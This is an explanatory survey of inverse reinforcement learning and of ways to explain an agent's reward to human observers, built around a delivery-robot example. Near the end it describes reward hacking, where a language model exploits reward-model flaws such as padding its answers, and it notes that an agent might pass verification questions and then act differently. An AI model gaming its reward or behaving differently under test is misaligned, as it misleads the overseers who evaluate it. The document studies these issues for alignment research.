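An observer who allows for rewards that depend on outcomes may need more environments. If they know what the front desk is worth, they can work out what each depot is worth by watching a Boltzmann-rational robot use two machines with different proportions of x and y. With three depots, they would need three different machines.

Some ambiguity about an agent's goals remains no matter how many environments we observe it in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can never be fully identified if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. For example, a robot that earned a point whenever it rained would behave exactly like an otherwise identical robot that didn't. This ambiguity is harmless because the robot can't affect whether it rains.

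An observer can therefore predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward completely. According to Rolland and colleagues, the prediction is guaranteed to be right exactly when observing the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about its reward. They tested this on a grid where a changeable wind pushed the agent off course. After they observed agents under four wind patterns, further patterns revealed nothing more about the reward. The inferred reward function still differed from the true one, but it led to the optimal policy under a new pattern. In the investment model, behaviour under two low levels of fluctuation was enough to predict behaviour under a much higher one.

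An explainer also has to choose which environments to use. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this choice for a learner that can ask for demonstrations in a fixed set of environments and wants to make as few requests as possible. It provides the first algorithms for this problem with a guarantee on how many demonstrations they need. In the teaching method of Larian and colleagues, the teacher makes a similar choice. An explainer's task is easier than the learner's because the explainer already knows the true reward function and can calculate which environment would rule out the alternatives.

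These results are less encouraging for human observers than for machines, because they assume the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, including the probability of each action, and how each environment works. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating these can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the environments are too similar. A machine that sends 50% of packages to x and one that sends 49% are enough in principle, but nobody would notice the difference by watching.

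People are more likely to learn an agent's goal from environments in which a different goal would lead it to make a different choice. Amin, Jiang and Singh, cited by Cao and colleagues, showed that an observer who can choose suitable environments can identify an optimal agent's reward up to scaling and an added constant, if the reward depends only on the state.

### Which ambiguities an explainer can ignore

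The scale of an agent's rewards rarely matters, because an observer can predict every choice an optimal agent makes without knowing it. To predict a noisy agent, the observer also needs to know how reliable it is. But if they have seen how often it makes mistakes of various sizes, they can predict its behaviour without separating its reliability, β, from the scale of its rewards.

An explainer can also ignore potential shaping as long as the agent's discount factor stays the same. It doesn't matter whether the observer thinks the robot earns its points for collecting a package or for delivering it, if the difference cancels out on every trip. This holds even if the layout of the grid or the behaviour of the sorting machine changes. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all gambles between trajectories from the same starting state in the same order exactly when they differ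 only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

Redistribution is more dangerous because it can stay hidden until the environment changes. An observer who concludes that the robot earns points for using the sorting machine, when it actually earns them for getting packages to x, will predict correctly until someone alters the machine. Features that always occur together cause the same problem. The remaining range of weights can also mislead an observer, but only in a future situation where different weights in that range lead to different behaviour. An observer who thinks the robot would take up to 3.5 extra actions to avoid a mud tile, when its limit is 3, will predict correctly in all four delivery grids but wrongly in a grid with three mud tiles and a ten-action detour. If the robot will never work in such a grid, the explainer doesn't need to correct that error.

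Before showing anyone the planned demonstrations, an explainer can check for these problems by listing the reward functions that fit them, calculating what the agent would do under each one in the places where it will work, and adding a demonstration wherever the predictions differ. For the sorting machine, one example in which every package goes to y would be enough, because an optimal robot that earns points only for x would take its package to the front desk.

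This check finds only the misunderstandings that the explainer has thought to include. If all the mud in the demonstrations is brown, an observer may conclude that the robot avoids brown tiles, and the check will miss this mistake if its list of reward functions mentions only mud. Showing the robot drive across a dry brown tile would correct the observer, but the explainer must first realise that someone might make the mistake.

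## Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

An observer who is wrong about how the agent chooses may rule out the true reward function and become confident in a false one. Researchers call the difference between the assumed and actual ways of choosing misspecification of the behavioural model. If the observer's assumption is correct, the true reward function always remains a candidate, even if they can't single it out.

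### Mistaking patience for a preference

Suppose the delivery robot can hand over a letter now for 1 point, or wait three steps and hand over a parcel for 1.5 points. Its job ends either way, and waiting has no other drawback. With a discount factor of 0.9, the parcel is worth 0.9³ × 1.5, or about 1.09 points now, so the robot waits. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers that the parcel's reward r satisfies 0.5³ r ≥ 1, which means it is at least 8 points.

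Showing the robot with other waiting times doesn't expose the mistake. If the wait is four steps, the parcel is worth only 0.98 points to the robot, so it hands over the letter. The observer now concludes that the parcel is worth at most 16 points. Every reward between 8 and 16 leads to the right prediction for every possible waiting time. An observer with the correct discount factor would have concluded from the same two choices that the parcel is worth between 1.37 and 1.52 points.

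The mistake matters when the robot can hand over either one parcel or three letters, all immediately. The observer expects it to choose the parcel, because they think the parcel is worth 8 and the letters 3. The robot chooses the letters, because the parcel is actually worth only 1.5. An exact observer then has no candidates left, so they at least know that one of their assumptions is wrong. An explainer who is unsure how patient people think the robot is should include choices like this, where all the rewards arrive at the same time.

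### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general definition of when such an error is harmless. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the one that describes the agent. Each turns a reward function into a policy. An agent with the true reward function R\* follows the policy g(R\*), and an observer with unlimited data infers some reward function R′ that explains this policy under their own model:

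f(R′) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is close enough to R\*. The definition also requires that f would work if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

"Close enough" can mean that R′ and R\* have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table lists the errors each standard model tolerates, assuming the observer has the right discount factor and transition function.

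| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong α, and others with no simple description | Wrong α |

A wrong β does no harm because the observer can compensate by rescaling the rewards. Suppose a robot with β = 0.4 loses 3 points for driving through mud and 1 point per action. It takes a two-action detour around the mud 60% of the time, but when the detour takes four actions, it drives through the mud 60% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 can explain both frequencies with penalties of 1.2 points for mud and 0.4 per action, which have the same 3:1 ratio as the true penalties.

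This works only if the observer can change every weight. If they have already fixed the penalty for an action at 1 point, they infer a mud penalty of 2.4 points from the first frequency and 3.6 points from the second. With a mud penalty of 2.4 points, they would wrongly expect the robot to cross three mud tiles more often than take an eight-action detour.

The Boltzmann model also fails if the agent makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose a fault in the robot's planner makes it drive through the mud at one junction every time, although a two-action detour is available. An observer who assumes β = 1 initially thinks the mud penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 3 points. After ten such trips, they give the true penalty of 3 a probability of about 0.00005.

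Behaviour that looks like random error can also be a response to information that the observer lacks, as in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey. If the robot makes a detour only after rain, when the mud is deeper, an observer who doesn't know about the rain may see it do so 73% of the time. The observer will then make the same uncertain prediction every day, even though the robot's choice is fully determined by whether it has rained.

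### Small errors in the discount factor or the environment

None of the three standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function. When Skalse and Abate proved this in 2023, they expected nearly correct values to lead to similar policies, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that however small the observer's error, the disagreement between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. On the paper's scale, 1 means opposite rankings of policies, and two unrelated reward functions typically score about 0.5.

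An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward, because potential shaping cancels out only with the right factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in the previous section went from A to C through B, for 2 points on the second step, instead of directly for 1. An observer who assumes 0.89 could explain this with a reward of 90.8 points for reaching B and −100 for going on to C, because 90.8 − 0.89 × 100 = 1.8. If they then learned the correct discount factor, they would value the route through B at 90.8 − 0.9 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than 1, and predict that the agent goes directly.

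Until then, the observer predicts correctly in this environment, and such large rewards are implausible. In the example of the letter and the parcel, an observer who assumed 0.85 instead of 0.9 would conclude that the parcel was worth at least 1.63 points, when it is worth 1.5. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

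An observer who is wrong about the environment can also infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the robot with the sorting machine earns 2 points for depot y and nothing for depot x. The machine sends half of its packages to each depot, so it is worth 1 point on average, and the robot uses it instead of the front desk, which is worth 0.5 points. An observer who thinks the machine sends 90% of packages to x calculates that these rewards would make the machine worth only 0.2 points, so they rule out the robot's true rewards. If they are sure that neither depot is worth more than 2 points, they conclude that x is worth at least a third of a point.

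To avoid this, the observer needs to know what the robot believes about the machine. If the robot itself wrongly thought that 90% of packages went to x, it would use the front desk. An observer who knew the real odds and assumed the robot did too would conclude that the rewards for the two depots total at most 1 point, when they actually total 2.

Skalse and Abate also studied small errors in the observed behaviour. If a Boltzmann-rational robot has tiny rewards, it acts almost at random, and so does a robot with the opposite rewards. One might make the two-action detour 50.02% of the time and the other 49.98%, so a slight error in the observed frequency could reverse the observer's conclusion about the robot's rewards. They prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. It need not be a problem when the agent being explained has clear preferences.

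### Options the agent did not have

An observer can know exactly how patient and reliable an agent is and still be wrong about what else it could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. Here the person is the agent and the robot is the observer, but the calculation is the same when a person observes a robot.

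The simulations of this mistake used four grids containing lava. A demonstrator took the best route available to it, and an observer compared that route with a set of alternatives that included routes the demonstrator didn't have or left out routes it did. The observer then acted on the rewards it had inferred. The table gives its average regret compared with an observer who knew the demonstrator's real options, over 24 simulations per row. The "best route" is the best one among the demonstrator's real options and those the observer imagined.

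| Routes the observer considers | Best route available to the demonstrator | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some imaginary ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real and some imaginary ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some imaginary ones | No | 0.23 |
| Some real and some imaginary ones | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because Freedman and colleagues used each pair of sets in both directions. If the demonstrator would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference. A few very large regrets raise the average in the last row, where the worst was 24.7.

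These disasters can happen when the chosen route is the worst of those the observer considers. Suppose a locked gate leaves the delivery robot with two routes of 12 actions, one across two mud tiles and one across three, and the robot takes the one with two. An observer who doesn't know about the gate and overlooks the three-tile route thinks the robot could have taken a dry route of 12 actions or crossed the same two tiles in 8. Passing up the dry route suggests that the robot doesn't mind mud, and passing up the shorter one suggests that it doesn't mind extra actions. An exact observer therefore rules out every reward function that penalises mud or extra actions.

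Freedman and colleagues suggest that a machine observer should assume too many options rather than too few. This makes the chosen route less likely to be the worst of those the observer considers. An explainer who knows the agent's real options can solve the problem more easily by marking the locked gate on the map.

### How likely the worst cases are

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about small errors. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose weights the observer gets badly wrong. But the agent's peculiarities have to affect exactly the actions in the demonstrations, which they think is unlikely in practice.

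Their main result is for an observer who picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable:

E‖w′ − w\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

Here w\* lists the true weights and w′ the inferred ones. D compares the agent's real choices with those the observer's model predicts. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which both the real and assumed models must satisfy. Roughly, the condition requires that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive.

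Under this result, the expected error goes to zero as the observer's model approaches the truth. The bound is on the squared error, so D has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error in the weights.

Hong and colleagues also bound D itself. If the observer assumes a discount factor γ′ and the true one is γ\*, then

D ≤ 2kR |γ′ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ\*))

where k is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. This limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1.5 points, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, it is about 5.5. By comparison, the divergence between a robot that takes the better of two routes 73% of the time and one that chooses at random is only 0.11. The formula therefore says little about the damage that a particular error will do.

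Experiments in three small grids give a better idea of the size of the errors. A simulated agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 point or take a more dangerous path to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. The agent either underestimated how often its moves would go astray or was less patient than the observer assumed. In both cases, the error in the inferred value was small when the agent behaved much as the observer's model predicted.

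Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Ten people played, and they often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate their play, then gradually changed the observer's model of the player from near-optimal play to this policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved, with no sign that small errors in the model caused very large errors in the inferred position.

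Skalse and Abate object to the theory on three grounds. Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between weights, which is a poor guide to how similarly two reward functions rank policies. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. And they don't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and describe a simple navigation task where strong log-concavity fails.

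The experiments don't settle the disagreement, because in each one the observer had to infer only one number. Such an observer cannot infer a large reward for one step and a large penalty for the next, which is how a small error in the discount factor leads to large errors in the inferred reward. The experimental results are therefore most relevant to observers who know which few features matter, like the participants in the studies by Lee and colleagues. Skalse and Abate's results show the risk with observers who might imagine almost any goal. Hong and colleagues' guarantee also holds only on average over behaviour sampled from the agent, so it doesn't cover an explainer who selects unusual recordings.

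### Rational and anti-rational agents

So far, the observer has had some model of how the agent chooses, even if it was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without one. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

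p(R) = π

The observer knows the whole policy and has to work out both p and R. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p that does for each reward function what p would do for its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so an agent that rationally pursues R behaves exactly like an anti-rational one that wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The delivery robot's behaviour has at least four explanations of this kind:

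| How the robot chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| It picks the route with the highest score | To avoid mud and unnecessary actions |
| It picks the route with the lowest score | To cross mud and take extra actions |
| It follows fixed rules, whatever the reward | Nothing |
| It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the actions it takes |

Watching the robot in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can fit its behaviour in any number of them. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The ambiguity in the previous section was milder because the observer knew how the agent chose and could rule out many reward functions.

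Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Adding little more than two minus signs turns a program for the first explanation into one for the second, so simplicity hardly distinguishes them. The last two explanations are also short. Any program that describes a planner and its reward function can also generate the policy, and it takes little extra code to turn a policy into a set of fixed rules or a reward for following it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than these two. The amount of extra code depends on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is small in any reasonable one.

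For people, they go further and conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably more complicated than the empty ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker for the delivery robot, because a route planner and three weights make a short program. The true explanation is therefore among the simplest, although it still isn't clearly simpler than its opposite.

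People nevertheless agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. For example, someone who sees the robot go round mud and decides that it dislikes mud has assumed, without learning it from watching the robot, that the robot is competent. This is a good assumption for a working delivery robot.

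### What an explainer can disclose

Unlike someone inferring human preferences, who has no access to the human planner, an explainer may have written the agent's planner and can tell observers how it works. If the delivery robot's software searches for the route with the highest score, telling observers this rules out three of the four explanations in the table. Stating the discount factor would prevent the mistake about the parcel. If observers believe these statements and can use them, the only remaining ambiguity is what exists even under correct assumptions.

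People may find it difficult to use details of how the agent chooses. "The discount factor is 0.9" means little to most people, and even someone who understands it has to apply it to every choice they see. People can learn the relative rewards from the choice between one parcel and three letters without any such calculation.

An observer who doubts the explainer's statement can't check it by watching the agent. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so an explainer could give a false account of the reward function and planner that fits everything the agent does. The observer would need other evidence, such as access to the agent's software.

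This reply is weakest for agents that learned their behaviour. A designer who trains a neural network by reinforcement learning knows the training algorithm and the reward function, but doesn't necessarily know the planner. The trained network may not calculate that reward or choose actions that maximise it. It may have picked up habits that earned reward in training but serve no purpose elsewhere. So the designer can disclose how the network learned without knowing what goal, if any, it has.

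### Agents that may have no fixed reward

Language models that act as agents are a clear case of this problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on text grids. The researchers prompted the model to reach a goal square, and it chose one move at a time with the whole grid in view. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

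The model's moves were usually consistent with trying to reach the goal. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The model also responded to objects that had nothing to do with the task. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, it fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with this key present and 76% without it, but the paper reports no significance test for the difference.

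An observer who assumed a fixed reward function might conclude that the model values keys. One such function could even explain both results. The model would often pick up a key when doing so didn't lengthen its path, and would only sometimes go out of its way for one. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour in these grids doesn't show which explanation is right.

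Arghal and colleagues also looked for the causes of the model's mistakes by training a small neural network, called a probe, to read the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it often missed walls. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid, 58% were optimal on the probe's map. They interpret this as evidence that many of the model's mistakes come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than from a lack of commitment to the goal.

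This evidence is suggestive but limited. A wrong move will sometimes look right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better (87%) than the recovered map (83%), which is surprising if the map represents what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to reducing each blurred position to a single square. They also altered the model's internal activity one layer at a time, at the positions where the probe read the map, but this didn't change the model's moves, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose.

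These results make it risky to infer such an agent's reward function in the usual way. A single value of β would not describe a model that makes few mistakes in small grids and many in large ones, and an observer who assumed one could mistake errors caused by difficulty for preferences. The prompt also set the goal in these experiments, so any reward function would describe the model together with its instructions, because a different prompt could give the same model a different goal.

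An explainer can still test whether a particular reward function is useful. If a reward for collecting keys describes the model well, the model should pick up keys less often as the detour gets longer, and this pattern should hold when the prompt calls the key a stone. If the model no longer goes out of its way for the renamed object, a reward for collecting the object would lead observers to wrong predictions.

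## Showing behaviour and stating the reward

An explainer who knows the delivery robot's reward function could tell the observer in one sentence that the robot loses 1 point for each action and 3 for each mud tile. Even the two best demonstrations only narrow the penalty for a mud tile to between 8/3 and 4 times the penalty for an action.

Stating the reward can also settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether the robot avoids mud or just brown tiles, and whether its reward depends on which depot gets a package from the sorting machine.

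But a person who knows the weights still has to work out what the robot will do. Even a 7 × 7 grid has 924 shortest routes between opposite corners, not counting detours, and each extra feature makes the calculation harder. If recharging is worth 3.5 points, the robot won't take a four-action detour just to recharge, but it will if the detour also avoids a mud tile. Both facts follow from the weights, but many people wouldn't notice either until they saw the robot act.

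### How much of the reward to state

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) classified explanations by the type of information they give about the reward, then compared a broad range of them in experiments with people. Direct explanations give the reward function itself. Abstractions group related features. For example, if a robot has separate penalties for mud, gravel and wet grass, its designer might tell people that it avoids rough ground. Other researchers have explained rewards less directly, for instance by showing samples of optimal behaviour.

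The experiments varied the number of features in the reward function. With more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Direct information worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information also increased workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information. When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

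Stating the reward directly is therefore a serious alternative to demonstrations. Huang and colleagues' driving experiments and Lee and colleagues' 2022 and 2024 studies had no group that was simply told the weights, so they can't show that demonstrations work better.

The comparison depends on what "understanding" means, though. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's. A statistical analysis found two components: agreement about the features and weights, and agreement about what to do. Someone who has just read the weights has an obvious advantage on the first, but not necessarily on the second.

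The designers of an abstraction usually choose the groups by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, calculate them instead. Let X be the features of a situation, Y its reward, and Z the group that the explanation puts it in. Their method chooses groups that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

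The first term is how many bits of information the group gives about the reward, and I(X; Z) is how many it retains about the features. Here β sets how strongly the method favours simple explanations and is unrelated to the Boltzmann parameter.

Suppose a robot drives over eight equally common kinds of ground. Four carry penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and the other four carry penalties of 2.9, 3, 3.1 and 3.2. Identifying each kind takes 3 bits. Dividing them into low-penalty and high-penalty ground takes only 1 bit, and an observer who knows only the average penalty of each group will be wrong by 0.1 points on average. Dividing them by colour might also take 1 bit, but if each colour included two low-penalty kinds and two high-penalty ones, the average error would be 1.45 points.

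Sanneman and her co-authors tested such explanations on a grid-navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples. In both, people reported a higher workload when the explanation contained more bits, and knew less about the reward's features when the explanation had larger errors. Larger errors also went with a poorer understanding of the agent's policy (what it should do) in the grid task but not in the sample-collection task, perhaps because the latter had a more complicated display.

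### Giving reasons for a plan

An explainer can also show the agent's behaviour and state the reasons for it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) does this for a robot that drives through a building and tries to limit its travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. The observer sees the planned route on a map, with its expected results. For each objective, the program then looks for another route that does noticeably better on that objective without being needlessly bad on the others. It uses a template to describe what the robot would gain and lose by taking that route, and to state that the gain is not worth the loss.

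Each of these comparisons constrains the reward weights. Suppose two routes are equally intrusive, and the robot rejects the one that is 5 minutes shorter because it would cause 0.4 more collisions on average. One collision must then be at least as bad for the robot as 12.5 minutes of travel. An observer who saw only the chosen route would have to think of the shorter one and estimate its risks to reach the same conclusion.

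Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method on 99 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and 50 people also saw the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

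The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is a different and much larger effect. Its statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's priorities | Plan and expected results only | With alternatives and reasons |
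|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different | 44% | 75% |

Without the explanation, a typical participant did slightly worse than a coin toss when the robot had the wrong priorities. People were about as confident in these cases as when the priorities matched.

The explanation gave participants an advantage in this task. They had to decide whether a better plan existed, and the explanation showed them up to three candidates whose costs they could add up. They could do this without understanding the robot's own trade-offs, so the study doesn't show that they could predict its route through another building. No group received the reasons without the plan, so the study also doesn't show how much each contributes separately.

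### Telling people what a robot is unsure about

People also need to understand a robot's goals when they are trying to correct them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns from a person how to carry a mug across a table. If the person moves the mug at very different distances from a laptop, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on something else. The model of the person's behaviour shows why demonstrations can't separate these explanations:

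P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

Here wᵢ is how much feature i matters to the person and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Behaviour depends only on their product, wᵢβᵢ, which is zero if either is zero.

The method therefore looks for features that vary about as much in the person's demonstrations as in simulated demonstrations that ignore them. It tells the person which features these are and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

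Twelve people tried three versions of this request with a real robot arm. In one, the robot gave no guidance. In another, it first carried out a rollout, moving the mug as its current reward function recommended. In the third, participants received a verbal explanation of which feature the robot was uncertain about, either distance to people or distance to the laptop. The researchers had told participants all four objectives in advance and ensured that the explanation always identified the right feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under every condition, 216 in total.

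The researchers used each person's demonstrations to update the robot's reward function. They then used the true reward function to measure how much this improved or worsened the trajectories the robot favoured, on a scale where the gap between the best and worst available trajectories is 1.

| Guidance | Change in true reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
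| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Verbal explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative on the change in reward (p < 0.001), although the gain was only about 2% of the scale. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

Much of the advantage came from how the learning program used the demonstrations. After an explanation, the program relied on people's demonstrations mainly for the named feature, on the assumption that they had concentrated on it. Without this adjustment, the change in reward was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.18). They argue that the assumption is justified only when the robot has directed people's attention. That is reasonable, but the study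 therefore supports the explanation and the adjustment used together, and gives little evidence that the explanation improved people's demonstrations.

Naming a feature also left people unsure what to demonstrate. When the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far from it as possible. Others moved the mug closer than before, apparently to show what distance was safe. Some of those who preferred the rollout liked having a specific path to correct. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

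These results concern the quality of people's corrections. The study didn't ask anyone to predict the robot's behaviour, which is a different ability. A person can give the robot an excellent lesson about laptops without knowing what path it would have taken, and someone who has watched a rollout may be able to predict the next one but misjudge which feature caused the problem, as participants often did.

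### Rewards that are too complicated to state

If a neural network calculates the reward, the explainer can get the reward for any trajectory but may have no short list of weights to show people. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) propose showing people pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward the network gives each one. They call the second trajectory a counterfactual, but the algorithm that chooses it doesn't model what the observer expected.

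The algorithm searches for pairs that score well on six criteria. The rewards should differ clearly, while the trajectories should be similar, short and realistic. They should start at a moment when the agent's choice matters, and each pair should add something to the earlier ones.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from 1,000 expert trajectories in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They trained a second neural network on 800 pairs to stand in for a human observer. Its predictions for new trajectories correlated with the real rewards at no more than 0.60, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. The network learned more from pairs chosen by the search than from random pairs.

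The results are weak evidence of what people would learn. The second network received 46 hand-made features for each trajectory and could train on hundreds of examples. It learned most from pairs with large differences in reward, and giving more weight to brevity didn't help it. People can compare only a few things at once, so brevity probably matters more to them.

Short comparisons can also mislead someone who wants to predict behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot can cross one mud tile or take a detour, and both trajectories stop after four actions, just after the direct route has crossed the mud. The direct route averages −1.75 points per action and the detour averages −1. These figures are correct, but they make the detour look better. The robot takes the direct route because the full detour is four actions longer than the direct route, which the comparison leaves out.

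### Questioning the agent

Someone deciding whether to use a robot may not need to know its reward function at all, only whether it will do what they want. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose the equivalent of a driving test, in which a person asks the agent a few carefully chosen questions. An agent with policy π is acceptable if, from every state s,

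V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

where V\* is the best return possible under the person's own reward function, V^π is the return that the agent's policy would earn, and ε is the loss that the person will tolerate.

Suppose the person wants a robot that makes the same choices as the delivery robot in the four grids from the section on choosing situations. Two questions are enough. The robot must prefer taking eight extra actions to crossing three mud tiles, and crossing one mud tile to taking four extra actions:

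8w_action > 3w_mud and w_mud > 4w_action

Both can hold only if w_action is negative and the penalty for mud is between 8/3 and 4 times the penalty for an action. The best two demonstrations establish the same limits. In teaching, the explainer supplies the situation and the answer, whereas in a test the person supplies the situation and the agent answers. The inequalities are strict because otherwise a robot with no preferences would pass and could then do anything.

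A test can take fewer questions than learning the agent's reward function, because it doesn't have to distinguish between acceptable agents, such as robots with mud penalties of 3 and 3.5. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can be enough to approve an agent for every environment with the same states and reward function, provided the person can build any environment and inspect the agent's whole policy in it.

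The guarantees are weaker in more realistic settings. If the person can only ask what the agent would do in particular states, a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent will make the same choice next time. People may also be unable to write down their reward function, so the researchers first infer it from people's preferences. In a driving simulator, the best tests based on a simulated person's preferences were always right, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time.

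The method for exact verification also assumes that the agent is rational, that its reward depends on features the person knows, and that its answers reflect the same reward function that guides its actions. A chatbot trained to give acceptable answers might pick the right route in both questions and still choose a different one when it controls a robot. A failed test shows that the agent is unsuitable but may not show much about what it will do instead.

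### When the explainer does not know the reward

So far, the explainer could calculate the agent's reward or ask the agent for its preferences. Someone who wants to explain a trained language model may be able to do neither. Developers often train these models to produce responses that a separate network, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, and the language model can learn to exploit its flaws, for instance by padding its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

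Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to reconstruct the reward by comparing a language model's responses before and after this training. They assume that training maximised the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. This implies that, for a prompt x and a response y,

R(x, y) = β log [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)] + c(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. If training raises a response's probability from 5% to 20%, the first term is about 1.4β. If it halves the probability, the term is about −0.7β. A habit that the model already had, and that training left unchanged, doesn't affect this term at all, however much it shapes the model's answers. The reconstruction therefore describes what training changed, which may be only part of what an observer needs to know.

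The method trains a network on sets of five responses, one from the trained model and four from the original. The network learns to give the trained model's response the highest score, and its scores are used as the reconstructed reward.

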